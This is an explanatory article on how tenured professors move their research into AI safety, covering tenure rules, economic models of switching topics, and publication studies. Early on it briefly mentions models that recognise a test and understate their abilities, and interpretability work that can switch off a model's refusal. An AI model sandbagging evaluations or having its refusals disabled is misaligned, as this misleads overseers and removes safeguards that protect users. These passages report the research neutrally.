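# How established academics redirect their research toward AI safety

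## What it means for a professor to redirect a research programme

Over the past decade, some established professors of machine learning, theoretical computer science, mathematics and nearby subjects have turned their work toward AI safety, which is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of this research concerns catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. These professors are senior entrants, people who built a reputation in one subject before coming to another. Each has a research programme, a connected set of questions, methods, students and grants that took years to put together, so they have much more to give up than junior recruits, who arrive as students or within a few years of finishing a doctorate. Redirecting a research programme means moving a substantial part of it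 to AI safety, which is more than publishing one safety paper among two hundred others or signing an open letter.

### AI safety, alignment and interpretability

AI safety covers a wide range of questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes the question of how to measure a model's dangerous abilities when the model can recognise a test and may understate what it can do. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people intend. A typical alignment question is how to train a chatbot to stop affirming a user's harmful beliefs, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that alignment research in practice deals with behaviour, because scientists still know little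 about what goals, if any, today's systems have. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher might ask which internal pattern makes a model refuse a harmful request, and whether an attacker could switch it off. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, reports work in which researchers could steer refusal, a result useful to both attackers and defenders. Interpretability can help alignment researchers check whether training had its intended effect, though *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns of false confidence if researchers misread what they find.

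These boundaries are loose, which makes it harder to say who has moved. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it. Under that usage, a professor who already works on instruction-following could start calling the work alignment without changing it. Silva and Oduro (2026) object in *Whose Safety?* that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out racial discrimination and treats it as an ethics issue. By that definition, a professor who has worked on bias in face recognition for ten years has done no safety research.

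### How a research group runs

University research groups are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post that estimates the size of the field, puts the professors' groups it lists at three to fifteen full-time workers each. The professor decides what the group works on. Doctoral students do much of the work, writing the code, running the experiments and drafting the papers, often alongside one or two postdoctoral researchers. The university usually pays most or all of the professor's salary, and grants from government agencies, foundations and companies pay for students, computing and travel. Each grant follows a proposal that describes particular work over a few years. The people who judge the next proposal look at the papers that came out of the last one, as do promotion committees.

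A professor who becomes convinced that AI safety matters cannot redirect a research group immediately. A student three years into a thesis on another topic needs to finish it. Funding for one project may not cover a different one, and reviewers in the new field do not know the professor's name. If the group changes only through the students it admits, the turnover takes about as long as a doctorate, which can take six years in the United States. The change is easier in one respect for mathematicians and theorists, who need little equipment and often work alone or in pairs. A mathematician can try out a safety problem for a summer with almost no effect on anyone else.

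Universities also struggle to match companies' computing resources and pay for research on large AI models. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. In exchange, universities offer researchers the freedom to choose their questions. Charities have begun to fund some of this research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page invites professors to apply for funding for students and postdoctoral researchers who work on existential safety. Such funding covers stipends, but the professor still has to find the time and expertise.

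### Tenure, permanent posts and leave

Tenure is a permanent academic post that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as financial exigency or the closure of a programme, according to *Tenure*, a statement by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Only about 21% of American academics have tenure, according to the same statement. In the United States a new assistant professor usually starts on the tenure track, a probationary period that leads to a review after about six years. Those who fail the review normally have to leave. Academe Blog's *Academic Due Process for Non-Tenure-Track Full-Time Faculty Members* (2015) explains that the AAUP believes academics outside the tenure track should also have the procedural protection of tenure after seven years of full-time service. Not all universities meet this standard.

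A tenured professor whose new topic attracts no funding keeps their job and teaching load but can lose their research group, because tenure doesn't cover students' pay or guarantee that grants are renewed.

British professors hold permanent contracts with weaker protection. Before 1988, British universities normally gave full-time lecturers tenure after three years' probation, as Turney reported in *Proposed Law Seen As Threat To U.K. University Science*. The *Education Reform Act 1988* set up commissioners to rewrite university statutes so that universities could dismiss academics for redundancy or for good cause. The redundancy rule applies to anyone appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. Almost everyone who has become a professor since then was either appointed or promoted to the post, so the rule covers practically every working British professor.

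Under the Act, redundancy includes cases where a university no longer needs the kind of work it appointed someone to do. This probably matters little to a computer scientist who moves from one branch of machine learning to its safety, and perhaps more to a pure mathematician whose department has no use for machine learning or safety research. The commissioners also had to consider academics' freedom to put forward unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. How much job security remains is disputed. UCU, the lecturers' union, says there is no real security left, but it does so in a formal allegation against the British government, which is not a neutral source. Court (1997), in *Memories of jobs for life*, thought the spread of casual contracts was a worse threat to academic freedom than the loss of tenure.

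Canada is closer to the American model and, on paper, stricter. Its tenure track generally lasts four to six years, according to *Renewal of Tenure-track Appointments*, a policy of the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). In its statement on tenure, CAUT (2015) accepts only financial exigency or proven grave misconduct as grounds for dismissal. If a university closes a programme, it must find the tenured professor another post. Actual terms depend on each university's agreement with its staff. Under the University of Saskatchewan's agreement, tenure gives professors a permanent position but does not protect them from being refused promotion.

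The two associations also disagree about post-tenure review, the periodic assessment of professors who already have tenure. CAUT rejects it outright, while AAUP's *Post-Tenure Review* tolerates it as long as its purpose is to help professors develop. A professor who changes subject may have few publications to show if a review falls two years into the change.

A professor can also try new work without resigning by taking a sabbatical or a leave of absence. A sabbatical is a period free of teaching, traditionally every seventh year, on full or partial pay. During a leave of absence, which is usually unpaid, the professor works for someone else, often for a year or two, while the university keeps the post open.

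### Five kinds of change

A professor can "move into AI safety" in at least five ways, which differ in what the professor risks. News reports and recruiters tend not to distinguish between them.

A professor can stay in the same post and change the questions their group studies, as Stuart Russell did at Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. This is redirection in the full sense, and the slow turnover of students and grants limits how quickly the group can change.

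Others split their time with a company. Anca Dragan is an associate professor at Berkeley and directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The company has models and computing power that no university can match. It also has a say in what its staff publish, and Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their publication rules starting around 2022.

Taking leave is the cautious option. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI. Because professors on leave can return to their posts, taking leave shows that they thought the subject worth a year or two, but it is weak evidence that their research programme at the university has changed.

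Some professors leave the university, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet did when he moved from the University of Melbourne to Timaeus, a non-profit that works on interpretability. Tenure may have given these professors the freedom to explore the subject, but resigning means giving up both tenure and their students.

Finally, a professor can speak in public about the danger without building a research programme around it. In a 2023 Rolling Stone interview that Silva and Oduro quote, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he thought digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Statements like his may well influence what other people study, but making them is different from redirecting a laboratory, and a list that mixes the two will overstate how much research has moved.

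### What the evidence can show

There appears to be no published count of professors who have redirected their research toward AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the closest estimate, about 1,100 full-time equivalents across the field, about 600 of them technical. It counts people at organisations its author could identify as working on AI safety. A commenter who does technical safety research in academia objected that this misses many academics who do not use the label, and the author agreed that it would leave out someone who splits their time between safety and other work.

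Existing lists of names do not show which professors redirected their research. The Future of Life Institute lists 63 faculty members in its community, of whom 28 are assistant professors. Most assistant professors do not yet have tenure, and some trained in safety from the start, so they had no older programme to redirect. Members apply to join, and entries can be out of date. David Krueger is listed under Cambridge, although he now teaches in Montreal. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has a list of 59 entries, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, but it is meant to help students find a supervisor, not to identify who changed topic. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists affiliated faculty from aeronautics, management science and other departments, but affiliation can mean as little as an occasional seminar.

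Publication records are more promising. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses a method that could be adapted to AI safety. It labels each computer scientist in each year by whether most of their papers were about AI. A change to the AI label from one active year to the next counts as a migration into AI, and a regression then tests whether academic age and earlier standing predict migration. The method could mislead, however, because professors put their names on their students' papers. Two new students with their own interests could flip the label of a professor whose own research has barely changed.

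Such records also help show how unusual a real change is. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that authors in five AI subfields mostly keep to stable topics from one period to the next. In the literature on AI safety and ethics, most authors appear only once. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) dropped everyone with a single paper in its collection, which left 4,564 authors, about 22%. Many of those dropped will be students at the start of a career, but any professors among them have contributed to the field without, as far as the record shows, redirecting their research.

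Seniority is also hard to measure, because years since the doctorate and reputation can give different results. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked language researchers as they shifted their papers from their own conferences to general machine learning ones. The shift was about the same at every career age, but the most cited quarter of authors cut the share of papers they sent to their home conferences by 8.4 percentage points less than the least cited quarter did. These researchers were changing venue, which is far easier than changing subject.

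Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This is strong evidence that the subject grew, but it doesn't show that established professors changed course. Students, company staff and newly hired faculty could have produced all of the growth.

The remaining kinds of evidence have narrower uses. Economic theory can identify which rewards and drawbacks should matter, but not how many people respond to them. Studies of careers before and after tenure usefully follow the same scientists over time, but they cover science in general. A grant record proves that a professor received money, but doesn't show whether the work would have happened anyway. Surveys collect opinions, and a professor may consider extinction a real possibility yet keep working on an unrelated topic such as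 compilers. Recruitment programmes have the most information about the people who applied to them.

Case histories are the only source that gives a professor's reasons in any detail, usually in the professor's own words and after the decision. They are also the most badly selected source, because people write about scientists like Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were already famous. What is true of a celebrated scientist with several prizes may not hold for an associate professor with one grant. Even if nine out of ten well-known senior entrants had tenure when they moved, that would not show that tenure makes the move possible, because nearly all well-known senior professors have tenure, including those who never considered AI safety. Settling the question would require comparing the entrants with professors who thought seriously about the change and stayed where they were, but hardly anyone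 records those cases. A professor who spent a summer on a safety problem and then went back to the old topic leaves at most one paper as evidence.

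## What economic theory predicts about changing topics

Economists treat the choice of a research topic as a decision with rewards and risks. Stephan's *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012) lists tenure, a job at a highly ranked university, an award and a raise among the things a scientist may gain or miss by staying with a familiar area or trying a new one. A professor considering AI safety has to compare how valuable their work would be on the old topic and on safety over the rest of their career. They also have to allow for the expertise, contacts, reputation and time they would lose by switching.

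In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied American mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and about a third of them settled in the United States. The newcomers crowded some fields and barely entered others. Under Borjas and Doran's rule, a mathematician in a crowded field leaves it only if the gain from moving outweighs the effort of learning new skills, finding new collaborators and perhaps changing university. Because moving always takes some effort, a small difference in value is not enough to make anyone switch. The rule therefore predicts that a professor who thinks AI safety is only slightly more important than their own subject will stay where they are.

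### A worked example

In an invented example, a tenured professor has 20 years left to work and produces one unit of research a year on the old topic. After a switch to AI safety, the professor would produce 0.5 units a year for five years while learning the subject, and 0.9 a year after that. The total would be 16 units, against 20 for staying. The professor would break even by valuing a unit of safety work 1.25 times as much as a unit of the old work. With only five years left, the totals would be 2.5 and 5 units, so the professor would have to value safety work twice as much.

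Suppose an assistant professor also has 20 years left but faces a tenure review after year three. The chance of passing is 0.8 for someone who stays on the old topic and 0.5 for someone who switches, and anyone who fails produces nothing more. Staying gives 3 units before the review and a 0.8 chance of 17 more, for an expected total of 16.6. Switching gives 1.5 units before the review and a 0.5 chance of 14.5 more, for an expected total of 8.75. The break-even figure is about 1.9.

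The same sums for other horizons give these break-even figures:

| Years left | Already tenured | Tenure review after year three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Tenure lowers the bar, and it does so most for people with long careers ahead of them.

The assistant professor could also wait and switch after passing the review on the old topic. This gives 3 units of old work and a 0.8 chance of 13.3 units of safety work. With these numbers, waiting beats switching before the review however much the professor cares about safety, because it yields more expected safety work (10.6 units against 8.75). If professors reason this way, changes of topic should cluster just after tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that about two-thirds of American faculty take up at least one new topic in the five years after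 tenure.

The break-even figure is higher for professors near retirement because the slow early years take up more of their remaining time. How much higher depends on how well their methods carry over. A professor whose methods carry over well might begin at 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5. The break-even figure is then 1.14 with 20 years left and 1.25 with five, so age hardly matters. The theory therefore predicts that professors who move late in life will mostly be those who can use their old methods on the new problems.

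### When the professor expects transformative AI soon

Some professors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years. A tenured professor who thinks only research finished in the next five years will count faces a break-even figure of 2, even if retirement is 20 years away. The same belief raises the stakes, so the professor may also think safety work matters ten times as much as the old topic. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger, because that depends on whether the professor thinks research can still reduce the danger. A professor who believes it is too late, or that companies will do the necessary work anyway, has a shorter horizon but no stronger reason to switch.

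A short horizon also weakens the case for waiting until after tenure. With five years left, an assistant professor who waits gets at most two years of safety work at half speed, or 0.8 units in expectation, compared with 2 units from switching at once. Anyone who values safety work more than 2.5 times as highly as the old topic should switch before the review and accept the risk of losing the job. So tenure should matter less to the most alarmed professors than to those who think the problem will take decades.

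### Why universities grant tenure

In the example, tenure removes the review. Universities may well have granted it for another reason. Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, models a department whose members choose their new colleagues, and argues that members without tenure will be unwilling to hire the best candidates. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010) explains the reasoning that professors who could lose their jobs by hiring someone better would make sure to hire only incompetent people.

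On this account, the freedom to change topic is a side effect of tenure. That freedom has limits, since Carmichael's analysis is consistent with universities closing entire departments when money runs short. The theory also suggests that tenure could help AI safety in a second way, by giving professors less reason to block the appointment of a young safety researcher who might outshine them.

Thursby, Thursby and Gupta-Mukherjee (2007), in *Are there real effects of licensing on academic research*, summarise a rival explanation by McPherson and Winston, who saw tenure as insurance for people who specialise narrowly and whose speciality may become obsolete. If it does, tenured specialists are under less pressure to retrain, so tenure makes it safer to stay with an old topic as well as to leave it. The worked example leaves out this effect because it holds old-topic output at one unit a year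 throughout.

### Tolerance of early failure

The example also treats the switch as permanent, although many professors can try a safety problem and go back. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models that choice over two periods. A worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new method with an unknown one. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and a success would raise the new method's estimated chance of working to 80%. A worker who plans to go back after a failure should try the new method if its initial chance is at least 38%. If four periods follow the trial instead of one, 23% is enough, because the worker has longer to use what the trial revealed. For a mathematician, spending a summer on a safety problem can likewise be worthwhile even if the chance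 of success is low.

Manso then adds an employer who sees results but not what the worker did, so a failed experiment looks the same as idleness. Ordinary performance pay therefore pushes workers toward the method they know. The cheapest contract that gets them to explore pays nothing for early success and pays well for later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure, because failure is then good evidence that the worker tried it.

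The threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and exploration, so job security does not always help. If the new work is much more burdensome than the old, the threat discourages exploration more than idleness, and security encourages workers to explore. If workers would gladly explore anyway and the only risk is that they slack off, the threat is useful. Manso thinks academic tenure encourages exploration, since researchers who know they will keep their jobs are willing to try directions that will probably fail.

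Tenure, however, supplies only part of the contract that Manso describes. The professor's students and computing still depend on grants. A run of short grants resembles the series of short-term contracts in his model, which costs more than one long contract and sometimes cannot induce exploration. Exploration also requires prompt feedback, so that people know when to give up. This may be a problem in parts of AI safety, because some methods are meant to control systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can test them on such systems yet.

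### Investment over a career

Life-cycle models use a scientist's age to explain research effort. In Levin and Stephan's model (*Research Productivity over the Life Cycle*, 1991), scientists do research partly because they love solving puzzles and partly as an investment in future earnings. The investment motive weakens toward retirement, when few years remain to collect the return, but the love of puzzles does not.

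Thursby and colleagues build on this by modelling knowledge as a stock that grows with each year's research and loses relevance at a steady rate. The stock makes later research more productive and raises the professor's salary. A professor who moves to AI safety can no longer use part of it, and a senior professor has more to lose than a student does. The loss should be smaller in subjects where knowledge dates quickly. A machine learning researcher whose methods from 2015 are already out of date has to keep relearning the subject anyway, while a number theorist's old theorems still hold but few of them may be useful in AI safety.

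Seniority can thus both encourage and discourage changing fields, which may explain why the experienced mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's study, who probably had tenure, were less likely to change fields than the younger ones. This is evidence against the claim that tenure makes academics more willing to switch, but it isn't decisive, because experience brings tenure, a shorter remaining career and more accumulated knowledge together, and the comparison does not separate their effects. These mathematicians were also reacting to new rivals in their own fields, and those with permanent jobs had less to fear from rivals, whereas a professor who moves to AI safety is usually drawn by the new subject rather than driven out of the old one.

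How hard it is to switch fields also depends on how many other people are moving. Before the Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans who entered a new field took a little over two years to produce their first paper in it. Afterwards, those who left the crowded fields took 5.1 years. Borjas and Doran suggest that this may be because many people were trying to enter the same areas at once, but they note that the mathematicians may instead have moved because they were already struggling to publish. *Paradigm shift* models the opposite effect, where each researcher who adopts a new approach makes it easier for the next to find an audience, co-authors, journals and funding. Both effects could occur in AI safety at different times. Early entrants had few colleagues to work with, while later ones may find that other groups have taken the most tractable questions.

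### Curiosity, conscience and identity

One objection is that professors do not choose their research by calculating how much output it will produce. Levin and Stephan's results give this some support. Productivity changed with age as the investment motive implies in five of the six areas they studied, but not in particle physics, where scientists often speak of being on a "religious quest". If professors who turn to AI safety feel the same way about it, approaching retirement should not discourage them much.

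The life-cycle models already account for curiosity, because they count the enjoyment of research as a benefit. Scientists get that benefit while they work, so someone who likes learning a new subject loses less from the five slow years and doesn't need a long career to make up for them. Curiosity can also keep people in their current field, since a professor who finds safety research important but dull needs larger benefits of other kinds to justify switching.

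The model can account for conscience only partly. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, and a professor who cared only about their own career would count very little of that benefit. For that professor, grants, students or prestige would have to make safety work worth 1.25 times as much as their old research. For others, concern for other people can make up some or all of the difference, and the model can include it as a higher value on safety work. The model works poorly for a professor who believes it would be wrong to continue their old research whatever the reward. An economist could give that belief infinite weight, but then tenure and the years to retirement would no longer affect the prediction.

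Identity is even harder to model. Someone who has been a complexity theorist for thirty years may feel the loss of that role, which the model can include as a switching cost. But changing subject can also change what a person values, and the model holds values fixed. After five years among safety researchers, the professor may judge the move by standards they did not hold when they made it.

Adding motives also makes the model harder to test. Whenever a professor moves into AI safety, an economist can say that safety must have mattered enough to them, and no single case could prove this wrong. Comparisons between groups are more useful. A professor's conscience is unlikely to change in the year of the tenure decision, so a jump in the number of professors changing topics then would be hard to explain without job security. A fall in moves near retirement would be weaker evidence for the investment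 motive, because people's values and energy may well change as they age.

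## What career records show about tenure and new topics

If job security lets professors change topic, the effect should show in what they publish before and after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues narrowed records of 314,141 academics at American universities that award doctorates to 12,611 people who rose from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's papers from the five years before promotion with those from the five years after. The sample covers 15 disciplines, including computer science and mathematics. It excludes the humanities, where books often count for more than papers, and particle physics, where publication records are unlike those in other fields. The study uses promotion as an approximation of tenure, since some universities grant tenure at a different point (Kellogg Insight, *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, 2025).

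### Output before and after tenure

The average professor publishes more each year until the year before tenure, and then stays close to that peak. However, output falls after tenure in mathematics, business, economics, sociology and political science, while it holds steady in the other ten disciplines, including computer science. Those ten mostly rely on grant-funded laboratories. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding may keep output up in these fields, while research in mathematics depends less on keeping a laboratory running.

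If he is right, tenure changes less for a computer scientist, whose group has to keep publishing to win its next grant, than for a mathematician, who can publish less and read about something new. But a fall in publications could equally come from more committee work or less effort.

Tripodi and colleagues compare these patterns with three accounts of what tenure does. The first is that tenure review selects people who would work hard under any contract. This is supported by the fact that hardly anyone in the sample stopped publishing after tenure. The second is that tenure is a prize, so people work hard until they get it and slacken afterwards. That fits the five declining disciplines but not the other ten, where most professors published more after tenure than before. The third, from Manso's model, is that security lets people attempt work that will probably fail. This account matters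 most for AI safety, and the evidence for it comes from what professors work on, not how much they publish.

The break in output comes at tenure whether people took six years after the doctorate to get there or fourteen, so age alone is unlikely to explain it. Tripodi and colleagues also matched the professors with people who took doctorates in the same year and subject but did not have tenure by the end of the period, had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or had joined American government laboratories. At two large universities, they used staff records to compare tenured professors with colleagues outside the tenure track. Output in all these comparison groups changed smoothly. This does not prove that tenure causes the break, because universities tend to grant it to people who have just had a run of success. Tripodi and colleagues also report these comparisons only for how much people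 publish, not for new topics.

### New topics and novel papers

To identify topics, Tripodi and colleagues linked any two of a professor's papers that cite at least one work in common, then used an algorithm to sort the linked papers into clusters. They counted a cluster as a new topic if all its papers appeared after tenure. By this definition, about two-thirds of professors took up a new topic within five years of tenure. About a third also dropped an old topic, and almost nobody switched completely.

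The two-thirds figure, which Kellogg Insight repeats, applies only to the 8,963 of the 12,611 professors who published at least five papers before tenure and at least five after. Elsewhere, Tripodi and colleagues report that about 5,000 started a new agenda, which is 56% of that group, and in their discussion they say only "more than half". The true share is probably between 56% and two-thirds.

A bigger problem is that this share has no baseline. Over any eleven years, many scientists will start a topic in the second half that they had not worked on in the first, whether or not they got tenure in between. A fair test would count how many topics the same people started in the five years before tenure, or would assign an imaginary tenure date to scientists who never had a tenure review. Without such a comparison, the two-thirds figure can't confirm the break-even model's prediction that changes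 of topic cluster just after tenure.

Tripodi and colleagues compared the novelty of papers from before and after tenure. They counted a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the pairs of journals it cites appear together less often than chance would predict. When they compared each professor's papers within the same subfield, those from after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. Within the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points. These differences seem too small to support Kellogg Insight's claim that tenured professors were "much more likely" to do research new to science.

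Novelty also rose without a sharp break at tenure, and it rose in papers on old topics as well as new ones. This suggests that part of the rise may come from gradual changes, such as growing experience or more collaborators, rather than from tenure itself. The novelty measure is also a poor fit for AI safety, because a machine learning researcher who turns to alignment may keep citing the same few conferences, and the new papers would then score no higher than the old ones.

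Tripodi and colleagues define a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. After tenure, professors published fewer hits, and hits made up a smaller share of their papers. Professors were also more likely than expected by chance to have published their most cited paper before tenure.

Among professors who started a new agenda after tenure, papers on the new topic became hits more often than papers from the same years that continued earlier work, but less often than the professors' pre-tenure papers on their old topics. This is mildly encouraging for a professor whose old subject is yielding less. However, the comparison includes only professors whose new topic produced a cluster of papers, so it omits anyone who tried something for two years and published nothing. Many of the new topics may also be close to the old ones, and a paper's impact falls as it moves further from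 its author's earlier work, an effect called the pivot penalty.

### Economists after tenure

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* They followed 980 academics from the top 50 economics and finance departments who had tenure before 2004, from five years before tenure to ten years after it. They counted papers in 51 leading journals and split credit for joint papers equally among coauthors.

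Economists' annual output fell by about 30% in the two years after tenure and by another 15% over the following eight. "Home runs", defined as the 10% most cited papers of each year, fell by 30% and then by another 35% over the same periods. Papers in the bottom 10% became more common. The decline was much the same among economists who began their careers at ten elite universities.

Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure, because greater risk-taking should produce more great successes as well as more failures, and only the failures increased. Committees and other duties seem unlikely to explain the decline, since a busy researcher would presumably drop the weakest projects first, which should not lead to more papers that hardly anyone cites. To check whether bold work simply takes longer to catch on, they looked only at papers that had had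 at least ten years to gather citations, and the pattern remained. Their evidence that success falls is stronger than their evidence that risk-taking does, because economists who merely put less care into each paper would leave a similar record.

They also tested whether tenure leads economists to branch out. Using 16,280 papers from the first fifteen years of economists' careers, they checked whether each one appeared in a journal from a subject area new to its author. They compared each economist's papers before and after tenure, adjusting for years since the author started and the number of areas the author had already tried. Papers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be in a new area after tenure, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Tenure made no clear difference to how often economists found new co-authors or published in new journals.

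In both studies, economists published less and wrote fewer highly cited papers after tenure. The apparent disagreement about new directions probably comes mostly from what each team counted. If an economist moved from minimum wages to immigration but kept publishing in labour economics journals, Tripodi and colleagues would count a new topic, while Brogaard and colleagues would count no new area. Brogaard and colleagues also put all general-interest journals into a single area, so they would miss some large changes of subject. However, they compared the years before and after tenure, while the two-thirds figure is not based on such a comparison.

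Moves into AI safety can resemble either kind of change. A machine learning researcher who starts studying sycophancy in chatbots can keep publishing at the same conferences, like the economist who turned to immigration. A number theorist who takes up interpretability would have to publish in a different area, and Brogaard and colleagues found no sign that tenure makes economists more willing to do that.

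### From one new topic to a redirected group

Taking up one new topic is a much smaller change than redirecting a research group. For example, a database researcher's group might publish 30 papers in the five years after tenure, two of which are about AI safety and share some references. Those two papers could be enough to count the researcher among the two-thirds, although the other 28 are still about databases.

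Professors who redirected their work may be missing from the figures. Tripodi and colleagues needed at least five papers from before tenure and five from after to find meaningful clusters, which removed 29% of their sample. A mathematician who spent three years after tenure learning about neural networks could easily have published fewer than five papers by the end of the five-year period. Someone with a large research group would stay in the sample, but most groups take longer than five years to turn over.

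The sample also leaves out everyone who failed to get tenure. If assistant professors who try risky new topics are more likely to fail their review, those who remain will be people who played safe or whose risks succeeded early. Their early careers would look more cautious than those of assistant professors in general, which would make the change after tenure look larger than it is. Selection probably also exaggerates the fall in hits, because a run of successes helps people win tenure and few can sustain one.

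Most people in the sample got tenure between six and fourteen years after the doctorate, and Tripodi and colleagues followed them for only five years after that. The best-known senior entrants to AI safety had held tenure for decades before they changed direction, so tenure cannot explain why they moved when they did. The career records are more relevant to an associate professor of 40 who is considering a safety project.

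### What tenure leaves exposed

Besides securing a professor's job, tenure offers some protection for saying unpopular things in public. The 1940 statement by the AAUP and an association of American colleges, which Brogaard and colleagues quote, lists freedom in teaching, research and activities outside the university among the purposes of tenure.

The research group still depends on grants. A computer scientist who spends a three-year database grant on AI safety may end it with too few results to convince funders in either subject. It is sensible to keep the old topic going while starting the new one, which may be one reason almost every professor in Tripodi and colleagues' sample kept at least one old topic.

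Mathematicians depend less on grants than laboratory scientists do, but grants still matter to them. Tripodi and colleagues found that professors in laboratory fields were generally more likely to win a grant after tenure than those in other fields. Mathematics was the exception, because individual grants, especially from the National Science Foundation, are common there. A mathematician who loses a grant may have to give up a student or some travel, but can usually continue the research.

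Pay can depend on grants too. American universities often pay scientists for nine months of the year and leave them to cover the summer from grants. In soft-money posts, which are most common in medical schools, researchers have to raise much of their salary this way. Tenure in such a post may guarantee little more than a title and a fraction of the pay, so researchers can hardly afford to work on a topic that no funder supports.

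Tenure also does little to protect academics from pressure on the university as a whole. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied how American economists reacted in early 2025, when federal agencies began to screen grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Economists at universities that rely heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely than those at other American universities to use flagged words in papers that touched on gender, race or the environment. The drop was similar when the researchers excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, so they suspect self-censorship was a more likely cause than lost grants.

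Rohner and colleagues found no strong evidence that senior economists reacted differently from junior ones. Seniority is only a rough guide to tenure, however. The overall effect was also smaller and no longer statistically significant when they classified economists by their own university instead of by their team of co-authors. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people with secure jobs ignore such pressure. The study didn't cover AI safety, but a safety group that depends on federal grants faces a similar risk. According to a count they cite, the National Science Foundation had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026.

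Open punishment for research seems to be less common. In a 2022 survey, 4% of American faculty said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research, academic talks or writing for the public.

Nor does tenure protect a professor's standing among colleagues, on which an associate professor's promotion to full professor still depends.

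## What publication records show about the cost of changing fields

Professors publish fewer hit papers after tenure, and those who change field face a further disadvantage. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 with their authors' earlier work, and 1.7 million American patents with their inventors' earlier patents. The further people moved from their previous work, the less likely the new paper or patent was to become a hit.

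### How to measure a pivot

Hill and colleagues describe papers by the journals they cite. They count how often an author's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, then do the same for the new paper. If **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the lists contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. The pivot therefore ranges from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change. For a paper with several authors, the pivot is the team's average.

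Suppose a complexity theorist, who studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, writes a first paper on alignment. The counts here are invented:

| References to | Theory conference | Theory journal | Machine learning conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the last three years | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| First alignment paper | 8 | 6 | 24 |

The numerator is 80 × 8 + 60 × 6 + 0 × 24 = 1,000. The lengths of the two lists are √(80² + 60²) = 100 and √(8² + 6² + 24²) = 26. The similarity is 1,000 / 2,600, or 0.38, so the pivot is 0.62. The average pivot is about 0.5, and papers whose author moves into a new broad field, such as from physics to biology, average about 0.7.

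The pivot shrinks as the theorist continues. After three such papers, a fourth has a pivot of only 0.22, even with the old papers still inside the three-year window. A professor who redirects a research programme should therefore expect large pivots only in the first few papers. The pivot would shrink more slowly if each paper were compared with everything the author had ever written. Hill and colleagues also tried that comparison and still found the penalty.

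The measure is less reliable in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Databases list each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who cites the same conference every year can appear to change direction. In an extreme case, all 80 of the theorist's earlier conference references might be to one year's proceedings. A routine new theory paper with 12 references to the next year's proceedings and 9 to the journal would then have a pivot of 0.64, slightly more than the alignment paper's.

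This may be why three small areas of computing, including distributed computing, show no penalty, although the larger areas of computer science do. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty across science as a whole when they sorted references into 154 fields instead of journals, which should avoid most of the problem.

### The size of the penalty

A straight line fitted to 1.3 million papers from 2010 gives a hit rate of about 9% at a pivot of 0 and 2% at a pivot of 1. On that line, the theorist's alignment paper has a 4.8% chance of becoming a hit, compared with 8.4% for a paper with a pivot of 0.1. Papers with the smallest pivots also get about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest get about 55% fewer.

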